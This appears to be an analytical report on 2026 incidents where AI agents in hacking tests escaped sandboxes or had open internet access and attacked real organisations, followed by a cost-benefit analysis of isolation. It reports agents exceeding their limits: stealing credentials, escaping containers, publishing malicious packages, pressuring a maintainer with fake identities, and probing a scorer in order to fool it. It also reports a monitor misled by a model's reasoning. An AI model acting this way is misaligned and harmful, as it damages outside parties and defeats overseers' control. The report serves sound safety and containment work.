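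On 10 July an agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face logins and shared them on the board. The next day agents used the logins and flaws in Hugging Face's software to extract passwords from its servers and then run commands there. By 13 July they had run code on 41 production servers, taken full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also broken into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used someone's account at another company to store files.

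Hugging Face detected the intrusion, cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Forlini (2026) concludes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate, because the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

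### 19 and 20 July: OpenAI stops the tests

The agents had meanwhile turned back to OpenAI's own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a security tool flagged unusual use of the mirror's credentials, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool itself. They also escaped from the mirror's container to the machine it ran on, using a recent, publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel.

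On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which recognised two of them from its own investigation. OpenAI then took much broader measures. It blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and required every job in its research sandboxes to use a microVM. At first it denied those jobs all outbound access. It also cut their access to the mirror, which it later removed from the environment. By 23 July it had shut down the research model's jobs and locked away the model's weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model.

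The 55 days run from the first access through the mirror on 26 May to these measures on 20 July. OpenAI began stopping individual test runs a day earlier, after 54 days, but 55 days is the better measure of the delay because stopping a run did not close the route for the next one. The delay was 23 days from the alert of 27 June and 15 days from the discovery of 5 July. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have had all the information throughout that time. It was spread across the company, and the people who decided to continue had seen only some of it.

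### The longer plan

OpenAI's later changes apply the lesson about the mirror to the whole research network. It now bars high-risk jobs from reaching the internet, even through another service. If a task needs web content, these jobs can use only stored copies. Their code must run in virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. The company is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can still contact, and developing tools that use its own models to test these boundaries regularly.

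OpenAI also now requires a second system to read the agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or tests. A severe alert pages staff at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers, and on clearer rules about who may stop or restart a run.

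Under the 30-minute rule, a run must pause unless staff can justify continuing it. On 27 June the responders knew that the scan was real, so the rule would have required them to pause the run if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe. The rule could have made an even clearer difference on 19 July. If staff had been paged at 12:03 and had paused the tests by 12:33, the agents could not have read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

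But a pause helps only if the company uses it to fix the right problem. If OpenAI had paused on 27 June and made the same repairs it made on 5 July, the agents might well have escaped again a day after the restart.

### Which measures were available earlier?

None of the controls that OpenAI imposed on 20 July needed new technology. The table shows how each would have affected the agents' route to the internet. OpenAI has published no figures, so the costs are estimates based on earlier sections.

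| Measure | When OpenAI took it | Effect on the route out | Likely cost if taken in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the shared login to the mirror | 5–6 July | Closed one route; agents found another | About a day's work |
| Require microVMs | 20 July | Little, because agents went out over the network | A short start-up delay and more memory |
| Cut outbound access, including the mirror | 20 July | Closes it | Supplying each task's packages in advance |
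| Read agents' reasoning during tests | After the breach | Doesn't close it, but raises an alarm | Computing time for the monitor |
| Stop the test run | 19 July | Closes it until tests restart | Late test results |

MicroVMs would have added little overhead to tests in which agents work for hours or days. OpenAI required them within a day, which suggests that it already had them available, although some jobs may have stopped until they could move. MicroVMs would have made it harder for agents to tamper with the software outside their containers. METR found that some agents had done this to fake the results of their commands. But microVMs protect the host, so they would not have stopped the agents from reaching Hugging Face through the network, as they did.

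Removing the mirror was the most important measure, but it would have taken more work. Someone would have had to put the necessary packages into the sandbox for each ExploitGym task. If that took half an hour per task, all 898 would take about 450 hours, or eleven weeks for one engineer. Agents would still sometimes have lacked a tool that nobody had predicted they would need. Training uses far more tasks, so it would have required much more work. OpenAI could have started with the hacking tests, because it had deliberately switched off other safeguards for those runs.

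OpenAI also had monitors that read agents' reasoning. It ran them on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved those monitors with knowledge of the incident, so the older versions might have done worse.

METR's reviewers used about $400,000 of computing credit to analyse some 1,300 transcripts, or about $300 each. At that price, monitoring 30,000 agents would cost $9 million. This is a rough upper limit, because the reviewers' AI assistants went through the material many times, and a monitor that reads each transcript once should cost much less.

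The remaining drawback was delay, and there is some evidence of how OpenAI's executives weighed it. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report based on emails and unnamed employees. According to the report, two employees told executives months before the breach that they were worried about poor monitoring of new models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said no extra security followed.

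*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, gives the company's reply. A spokesman said OpenAI takes every security concern seriously and has channels for raising them, but recognises it needs to improve faster. Employees also told the newspaper that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, make most everyday security decisions. This doesn't show that either of them knew about the warnings in June and July.

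OpenAI can't have put speed ahead of safety in every case, because it was willing to stop a model when the people in charge recognised an escape. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that, the day before OpenAI disclosed the breach, it described pausing an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub.

OpenAI lost far more time than an earlier pause would probably have taken. After the breach, it suspended research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed them one at a time. Some were still waiting in late August, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning for two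 weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

The breach caused only part of that delay. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also judged that Astra, another unreleased model, posed a critical cybersecurity risk, which required a pause under its own policy. OpenAI has said that the work since the incident came at significant cost and delayed its research, but it hasn't said how much was due to each cause.

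### The tasks that nobody could solve

Some agents looked for a way out more often than others. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss a given unsolved task there as a given solved one.

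Some of those tasks may have no solution. ExploitGym estimates that in 30–40% of its tasks, the agent can't break in with the flaw it has been told to use. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Both figures can be right because OpenAI's scoring checked only whether the agent got the flag, not how, so a model could have passed some of these tasks without using the assigned flaw.

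The link between unsolved tasks and the message board doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the break-out. Agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the board. Some had far more reasoning effort than OpenAI's customers can buy. But the cases in May also fit the explanation that impossible tasks were the cause, because the agents started probing the mirror when they couldn't get what their task required.

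According to METR's review, within hours of setting up the July message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and believed the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version did not check whether they had used the intended flaw, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed.

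This matters for isolation because a restriction can itself give an agent a reason to get round it. If a sandbox blocks a file that a task needs, and the agent gets no reward for reporting the problem, its only way to succeed is to look for a gap in the sandbox. OpenAI now trains its models to point out broken tasks and stop. It could also have dropped the 198 tasks from the test with almost no engineering work. But some of them may be solvable, and a task that no earlier model has solved is useful for testing whether a new one is more dangerous.

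OpenAI's products also come with instructions to stay within bounds, which these tests left out. After the incident, the company built a test to measure how often a model attacks the systems around it while working on ExploitGym. It found that such attacks can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. Because OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, the result doesn't show how much the instructions achieve alone. The company describes similar experiments with Codex as preliminary.

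If the attack had shrunk in the same proportion, about 7 agents would have joined it instead of 700. That reduction would have cost almost nothing and might have prevented the breach, because the agents depended on one another's discoveries. But any one of the seven could still have found the way out through the mirror. The added instructions might also make a model hold back in the test itself, which is meant to measure its full ability.

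### How far the evidence can be trusted

Almost everything known about the warnings and decisions comes from OpenAI, which has legal and commercial reasons to present them favourably. But it published some embarrassing facts, such as the advice of 27 June, and acknowledges that early signals should have led to an earlier response. The security company CrowdStrike helped check OpenAI's main findings. Hugging Face's investigation supports the account of the breach, since it and OpenAI found the same stolen credentials.

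The reasons for the decisions are mostly unknown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially none of the employees' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether the on-call staff in June misjudged the danger, lacked the authority to stop a test or felt pressure to keep it going. Each problem would need a different remedy, and the 30-minute rule deals best with the first two.

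The known list of warnings may be incomplete. Nolan (2026) reports that a group of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, in events that closely resembled those before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

The outside review can't settle these questions. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and focused on the events of 7 to 13 July. They had the agents' transcripts and messages, so their findings about what the agents did are much stronger than a summary of OpenAI's account would be. But the agreed scope left out the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards, and the company's investigation and remedies. The reviewers also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although agents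 running on that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the review, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes this.

A fuller review may now be harder to arrange. In a September letter to OpenAI, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of the failures. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff around the start of October. Two had worked on the investigation, and one of those was METR's technical contact. He says OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. The company says the three broke its rules on handling information, and it doesn't connect the dismissals with METR or the incident. In a joint letter,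 the three said they feared OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors much less access.

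## What did others find when they checked their own test environments?

Anthropic began searching its own hacking tests two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, had left internet access on. The same fault had let models from OpenAI, Meta and Google attack real targets. The UK's AISI also found agents acting against real people, but it had deliberately given them internet access.

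### Anthropic's review

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The search began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day after finding the first suspicious transcripts. By the next day it had identified six runs, across three incidents, in which Claude got into real systems. The earliest dated from April.

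Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the agent had to get a flag from a fictional company's machines. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But the machines were online, so the agents could reach the internet without breaking out of anything.

The worst damage came from an exercise whose fictional company had the same name as a real website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its intended target and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real but carried on.

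Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.

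In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything, so they might never have found out without its search.

In August, while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a batch that its earlier search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. Its software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found no other cases as serious.

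Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September it said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the July account, the research model had stopped by itself, but it continued the attack in most of its re-runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

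A developer therefore can't rely on a model to detect an open connection and avoid using it. Anthropic still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### What the missing checks would have cost

Anthropic names several checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It could have validated every path to the internet before each test, watched the logs live, and reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It doesn't say what these checks would have cost, so the figures here are rough estimates.

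A script can check for open network paths by trying to contact an outside address, and stop the test from starting if it gets an answer. It has to run on every machine in the exercise that the agent might take over, because any of them could have its own connection. The runs in these incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a 10-second check would have added about 0.03% to the shortest. An engineer might need a few days to write the script and add it to a partner's test environments. The check would have caught Irregular's fault, but not the hole in OpenAI's package mirror.

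Live monitoring also takes little work when a test is supposed to be sealed, because any connection to a public address is a fault. A simple rule applied to the network logs can raise the alarm, and it takes another few days' engineering and very little computing. Having somebody available to respond at night costs more, but isn't needed if the rule also stops the test.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning costs more and can be less reliable. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written that everything was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half.

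Anthropic took two days to find the first three incidents by reviewing old transcripts. If it had run the same search at the end of April, it could have found the earliest case almost three months sooner and closed the connection. Wider searches cost more. At an assumed 10 cents per transcript, having a model read 9.2 million transcripts would cost $920,000. A search also covers only the runs that somebody thinks to include, and Anthropic missed one batch.

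The easiest measure was to specify in the prompt which systems were part of the exercise, which takes minutes per exercise. Anthropic hadn't done this in any of its prompts, and the company thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone online if it had. Doing so might well have stopped Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often in re-runs with hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 was harder to deter, so a better prompt is a poor substitute for closing the internet connection.

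### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic had already spent the spring improving its isolation. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it had set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. But this effort overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". While the company did this expensive work on its own network, a partner's test environment lacked a check that would have taken seconds.

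After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. By 31 August it had carried out the following changes:

- A classifier now watches hacking tests as they run. If an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.
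- High-risk hacking tests inside the company run in stronger sandboxes, which Anthropic also has its models attack to find weaknesses.
- A similar classifier covers the riskier training tasks. Most training had resumed, but some tasks were still waiting for a manual review or a newer classifier.

Anthropic also searched recent tests run in its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking into outside systems. It did find that, like Irregular, it had made configuration errors, several of which models had used. It was still fixing these at the end of August.

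External hacking tests have resumed under new rules. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the model, and the evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. Before a series of tests begins, the evaluator should have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the exercise can be solved. A person or an automated system must also monitor each run live. Prompts must now give instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of describing the environment. In the earlier tests, the models were falsely told that there was no internet, which gave them a reason to treat real websites as fake.

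Newer models caused harm or tried to escape less often in Anthropic's tests, but they still need a sandbox. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In separate tasks that couldn't be finished inside the sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The program that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so rates in real use are probably lower.

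METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information with METR. It is much broader than the arrangement at OpenAI, where outside reviewers had six days.

In October, Anthropic disclosed more activity by its agents. Willison quotes a New York Times report that they had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the US State Department's website. The department didn't process them.

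### One evaluator, four developers

Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July. Irregular says it notified all the affected developers in late July (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), so the others probably found out because of Anthropic's search.

OpenAI described its case in early August. According to its explanation, which Willison quotes, a fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and a model exploited the real website because the test was connected to the internet by mistake.

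On 5 August, Meta confirmed a similar incident that the news site The Information had reported. Meta said that Irregular had inadvertently given a Meta model internet access and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites unnamed sources who said the model, Muse Spark 1.1, changed the victim's internal systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the fictional target in this test also shared its name with a real company.

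Meta gave few other details, and Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called its statement "very brief and vague". Senator Blunt Rochester wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to question the company's sandboxing, its ability to detect such incidents as they happen, and how it decides to weaken safeguards during tests (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

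Google took longest to go public. Its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using credentials it found in a public repository. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google learned of the incidents at the end of July and felt they didn't require public disclosure. The company's reasons, which Willison quotes from the Wall Street Journal, were that the model had caused no harm and had stopped as soon as it identified each target as real. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, when the newspaper asked about them.

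The developers and Irregular share responsibility for these failures. Irregular ran the environments and told the Journal that the model wasn't supposed to be able to get online. But a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that evaluations of this kind typically have internet access. Each could easily have assumed that the other had settled the question. Anthropic told its models that there was no internet access but didn't test whether this was true.

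Anthropic now says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible rule for any developer, because the developer decides whether to hand over an unreleased model without the usual filters and can refuse to start until somebody has shown that the environment is sealed. If both companies run the 10-second check, the second check adds only 10 seconds and can catch a mistake in the first.

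The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the incidents reveal a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not independent failures by each model. This is right about the open connection. Irregular has said that Meta's and Google's cases involved the same fault as Anthropic's, so the four developers are not four separate examples of bad isolation. But the supply chain doesn't explain why Gemini stopped and Opus 4.7 carried on.

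Irregular says it has fixed all the known problems. It is also preparing a white paper on how to contain agents during hacking tests, according to The News.

### The UK institute's deliberate internet access

AISI intentionally let agents download tools from the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, because it wanted to measure what a capable attacker could do. It ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, including actions against real people or organisations.

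The overall rate was 10 in 122 runs, but it varied widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). Mythos 5 took the other 17, across nine of its 43 runs (21%). The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code ran it in an isolated environment, which limited what the agent could reach. The security company in Anthropic's PyPI incident was less careful. Its scanner apparently treated registry packages as safe to install, so the company lost its credentials.

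AISI's security team noticed the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Its general monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test itself, so the alert depended on the agent using this unusual route. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

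AISI says it had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't revisit that decision quickly enough. It already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it wouldn't have had to develop new ones for this one. An allowlist would have blocked the file-transfer service that the agent used to send people malicious files. It would have been less effective against the attack on the open-source project, because an allowlist for downloading hacking tools would probably include GitHub. AISI would also have had to block requests to post or change anything there.

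Clearer instructions might also have helped. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faulty prompt only partly explains their behaviour.

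AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding live monitoring and checks that every task can be solved as intended, and is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3

Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, didn't disclose the incident involving its Kimi K3 model. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) attributes the finding to Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity company. Forkast explains that the test used AISI's open-source Inspect framework, although some accounts describe the setting as a British government sandbox.

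A leak in the sandbox let Kimi K3 reach GitHub. The model downloaded the benchmark's files and read the answers, but did not attack anyone. The OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, also records no direct harm.

Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged the leak but said Kimi's use of it suggested that the model lacked the internal guardrails of other models. The incident is weak evidence for this, because copying answers is common among capable models. In Jain's tests, Claude Opus 4.8 had also looked up the published fix in most of its successful runs when it had network access. The incident mainly shows that the sandbox was badly configured.

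In October Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The company did not link the change to the August test. The change limits what the model can do if it gets online, but not whether it can get online. Moonshot could not control that for most users, because it publishes its models for others to run, and whoever runs one has to provide the sandbox.

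### How the cases compare

| Case | Type of failure | Detected by | Time to detection | Who was harmed | Adopted afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents broke out through a package mirror | Hugging Face | About 2 days from the start of the breach | Hugging Face and others | No internet access for high-risk jobs |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Internet left on by mistake at Irregular | Anthropic | Up to about 3 months | Three organisations; 15 systems installed a malicious package | Live blocking, stronger sandboxes, rules for evaluators |
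| Anthropic, fourth incident | Same | Anthropic | About 7 months | Unnamed third parties | Search of 481 million transcripts |
| Google | Same | Irregular told Google | 2 to 3 months | Three companies accessed; Google reports no harm | Changes to Irregular's testing |
| Meta, and OpenAI's test at Irregular | Same | Probably Irregular or Anthropic | Unknown | One organisation in each case | Irregular's repairs |
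| AISI | Internet access allowed on purpose | AISI's security team | Up to 3 days | People targeted; AISI found no resulting harm | Access only if justified, live monitoring |
| Kimi K3 | Leak in the sandbox | Frontier Security | Unknown | Nobody | Weaker hacking ability in the next model, with no stated link |

Detection took days when a security team was watching live systems and months when someone had to go back through old transcripts. Differences in the agents' skill don't fully explain this gap, since Mythos 5 was involved in both a case found within three days and one found much later. Hugging Face and AISI caught their intruders with ordinary security monitoring that had not been built for AI agents.

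### Did one disclosure lead others to look?

Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and it started within two days. The review found attacks by Anthropic's own models. The company's warning to Irregular then probably led to the discovery of attacks by Google's and Meta's models, and of another by OpenAI's.

AISI is a counterexample. Its agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, in a test with open internet access and no live monitoring. The disclosure hadn't yet led AISI to change that test, perhaps because it seemed irrelevant. OpenAI's agents had broken out of a restricted environment, whereas AISI's had no network restrictions to break. AISI found the problem through its own alert and only afterwards began auditing its older tests.

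Developers that search for incidents must also decide whether to tell the public what they find. Anthropic published its findings a week after it started its search. Meta and Google confirmed theirs only after journalists had found out. Fortune (2026) describes Meta's admission as one in a string from leading AI companies. Disclosure should have been easier by August, when a developer admitting to such an incident would no longer have stood out, but Google still said nothing publicly until mid-September.

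The Wikimedia Foundation also checked its public websites after outside researchers showed that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis as message boards. Willison reports that it found edits by the agents, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Some of the edits dated from May, almost five months before anyone publicly connected them with OpenAI's agents.

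The models in these cases came from five developers. Anthropic has described a broad search of its past tests, and OpenAI has reviewed its training and test runs since the breach. Google, Meta and Moonshot have not reported a comparable search, and Google's and Meta's statements to the press cover only incidents that were already public. Some of these three may have searched without saying so, because a company that finds nothing has little reason to announce it. Silence from other developers, such as xAI or Mistral, could mean that they found nothing, never looked, or found an incident and kept it private, as Google did for about seven weeks.

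## When is isolation worth its cost?

Isolation is worth its cost if the harm it prevents outweighs the computing time, labour, delay and lost usefulness that go into it. For one run of an agent, it pays if

*e* × *p* × *L* > *c*

where:

- *p* is the chance that, without the isolation, the agent reaches outside systems and does harm during the run
- *L* is the loss when that happens, added up over everyone who suffers it
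- *e* is the share of those cases that the isolation prevents, from 0 to 1
- *c* is the cost of the isolation per run.

The left side is the loss that the isolation prevents on average, and so the most that anyone should pay for it.

A cheap measure can fail this test if it protects the wrong boundary. MicroVMs would have cost OpenAI little, but its agents reached Hugging Face over the network, so *e* would have been close to zero for that breach. The cost can also be negative, because a developer who reads 100 permission prompts a day may save more time with a sandbox than its upkeep takes. The sandbox is then worth using even if the agent never does any harm.

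### What Anthropic's count implies

Few organisations have published numbers from which an outsider could estimate *p*. One exception is Anthropic, whose July 2026 review found six harmful runs among 141,006 hacking tests, which is about 0.0043%, or one run in 23,500. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment, so *e* can be taken as 1. The losses are unknown, but if each harmful run caused $1 million of damage, isolation would have been worth up to about $43 per run, or $6 million for the whole set.

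The table shows how the limit changes with other values of *L* and *e*.

| Loss per affected run | Isolation prevents all cases | Prevents half | Prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $0.43 | $0.21 | $0.04 |
| $1 million | $43 | $21 | $4 |
| $4.88 million | $208 | $104 | $21 |
| $100 million | $4,255 | $2,128 | $426 |

The third row uses IBM's estimate of the average cost of a data breach in 2024, cited in *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026). An agent that reads a few hundred database records may do much less damage than that, and one that plants malicious code in popular software could do much more.

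Some measures are worth their cost under almost any assumption. A script that checks for an open internet connection might take an engineer a few days to write, at a cost of about $5,000, or 3.5 cents for each of the 141,006 runs. If the script had prevented all six harmful runs, it would have paid for itself as long as those runs caused an average loss of at least $833 each.

If 150 engineers each spent two months on Anthropic's much larger security effort in the spring, at $20,000 a month, their time cost $6 million, as much as the whole assumed loss. The work did nothing to prevent these incidents, because Anthropic overlooked outside evaluations. But it protected model weights and customers' data, so six bad test runs aren't enough to judge whether it was worth the money.

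### Why the rate may not carry over

Six cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. Even if every run were independent, six cases would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.0016% to 0.0093%, which puts the limit between $16 and $93 per run. The runs weren't independent, since four of the six cases were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company.

The count of harmful runs is also incomplete. Anthropic later found a seventh, and victims who hadn't noticed an intrusion were unlikely to report it. The 141,006 runs were those in which Claude could have reached the internet, but far fewer may have had an open connection. If only one in ten did, the rate of harm among connected runs would be ten times higher, and isolating one of them would be worth about $430.

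The figure is probably much too high for ordinary work, because these agents had instructions to break into computers and ran without the filters that Anthropic puts on its public models. An agent fixing a date bug has no such instructions and less freedom. But agents in AISI's tests went beyond their limits in 10 of 122 runs, a rate about 1,900 times as high as Anthropic's. At $1 million per case, that would justify spending $82,000 per run on isolation. AISI found no resulting harm, so its average loss was far smaller. An organisation that took *p* from one set of tests and *L* from the other would get a meaningless answer.

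The rate also changes with each model, as Anthropic's simulated exercise showed.

An organisation that can't estimate *p* can still work out how high it must be for a sandbox to pay for itself. Suppose a sandbox takes a programmer five minutes of upkeep a day and saves no time on prompts. At $60 an hour and 250 working days a year, that costs $1,250 a year. If a serious accident would cost $50,000 and the sandbox would prevent 80% of such accidents, the sandbox pays for itself when the chance of an accident is above about 3% a year. Most people can form a view on whether their risk is above or below 3%.

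When agents work together, the cost of isolation is best compared with the expected loss from the whole test. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in one breach, so dividing the loss by the number of runs is a poor measure of the risk from any single run. To remove the package mirror, OpenAI would have had to prepare packages in advance for every ExploitGym task, which might have taken 450 hours, or $45,000 at $100 an hour. If OpenAI had estimated a 5% chance of a breach and expected removing the mirror to prevent 90% of breaches, the work would have been worth its cost for any loss above $1 million.

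### When somebody else bears the loss

*L* includes everyone's losses, but the organisation that pays for isolation may bear only some of them. If its share is *s*, isolation pays for the organisation only if

*e* × *s* × *p* × *L* > *c*

With Anthropic's count, a $1 million loss and *s* = 0.1, the justified spending falls from about $43 per run to about $4. Any measure that costs between those two amounts would benefit society but lose the firm money. At $10 per run, for example, isolating all 141,006 runs would cost $1.4 million and prevent $6 million of damage. The firm would save only $600,000, so it would be $800,000 worse off.

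The share *s* also depends on whether anyone discovers the breach. If the victim never notices and the developer never looks, the developer bears almost nothing. A breach that becomes public can cause the developer large losses, as when OpenAI had to suspend research, and liability or regulation can raise *s* further. A firm that ignores the chance of exposure will underestimate *s*.

The gap matters for how widely firms use agents as well as how they isolate them. In Choi's economic model, when losses fall on outsiders, there are more cases in which society would be better off if firms used AI less as it became more capable.

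### The Gordon–Loeb model

The basic test suits a yes-or-no decision about one measure. A firm that can vary its spending also has to decide how much to spend. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out an answer that security managers still use.

In their model a firm has some information to protect. An attack comes with probability *t*, and succeeds with probability *v* if the firm adds no security. A success costs the firm λ, so its expected loss is *v* × *t* × λ. If the firm spends an amount *z*, the attack's chance of success falls from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), and the firm's net benefit is

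[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] × *t* × λ − *z*

Each extra dollar spent on isolation prevents less expected loss than the one before, so a firm should keep spending until the next dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected loss.

If spending $1.5 million halved the $6 million expected loss from Anthropic's count, and spending $3 million cut it to a third, the first $1.5 million would prevent $3 million of loss. The next $1.5 million would prevent only another $1 million, so it wouldn't be worth spending, even though the full $3 million would pass the basic test by preventing $4 million. When returns diminish in this particular way, the best amount to spend is exactly $1.5 million, or 25% of the expected loss.

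Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of *S*, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. For Anthropic's tests, that limit would be $2.2 million, or about $16 per run. Since λ counts only the firm's own losses, the limit for a firm that bears a tenth of the damage would be about $1.60 per run.

In one of the two families, very exposed information can be so expensive to secure that the firm should spend nothing on it. In one example with a potential loss of $400,000, security spending makes sense only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%.

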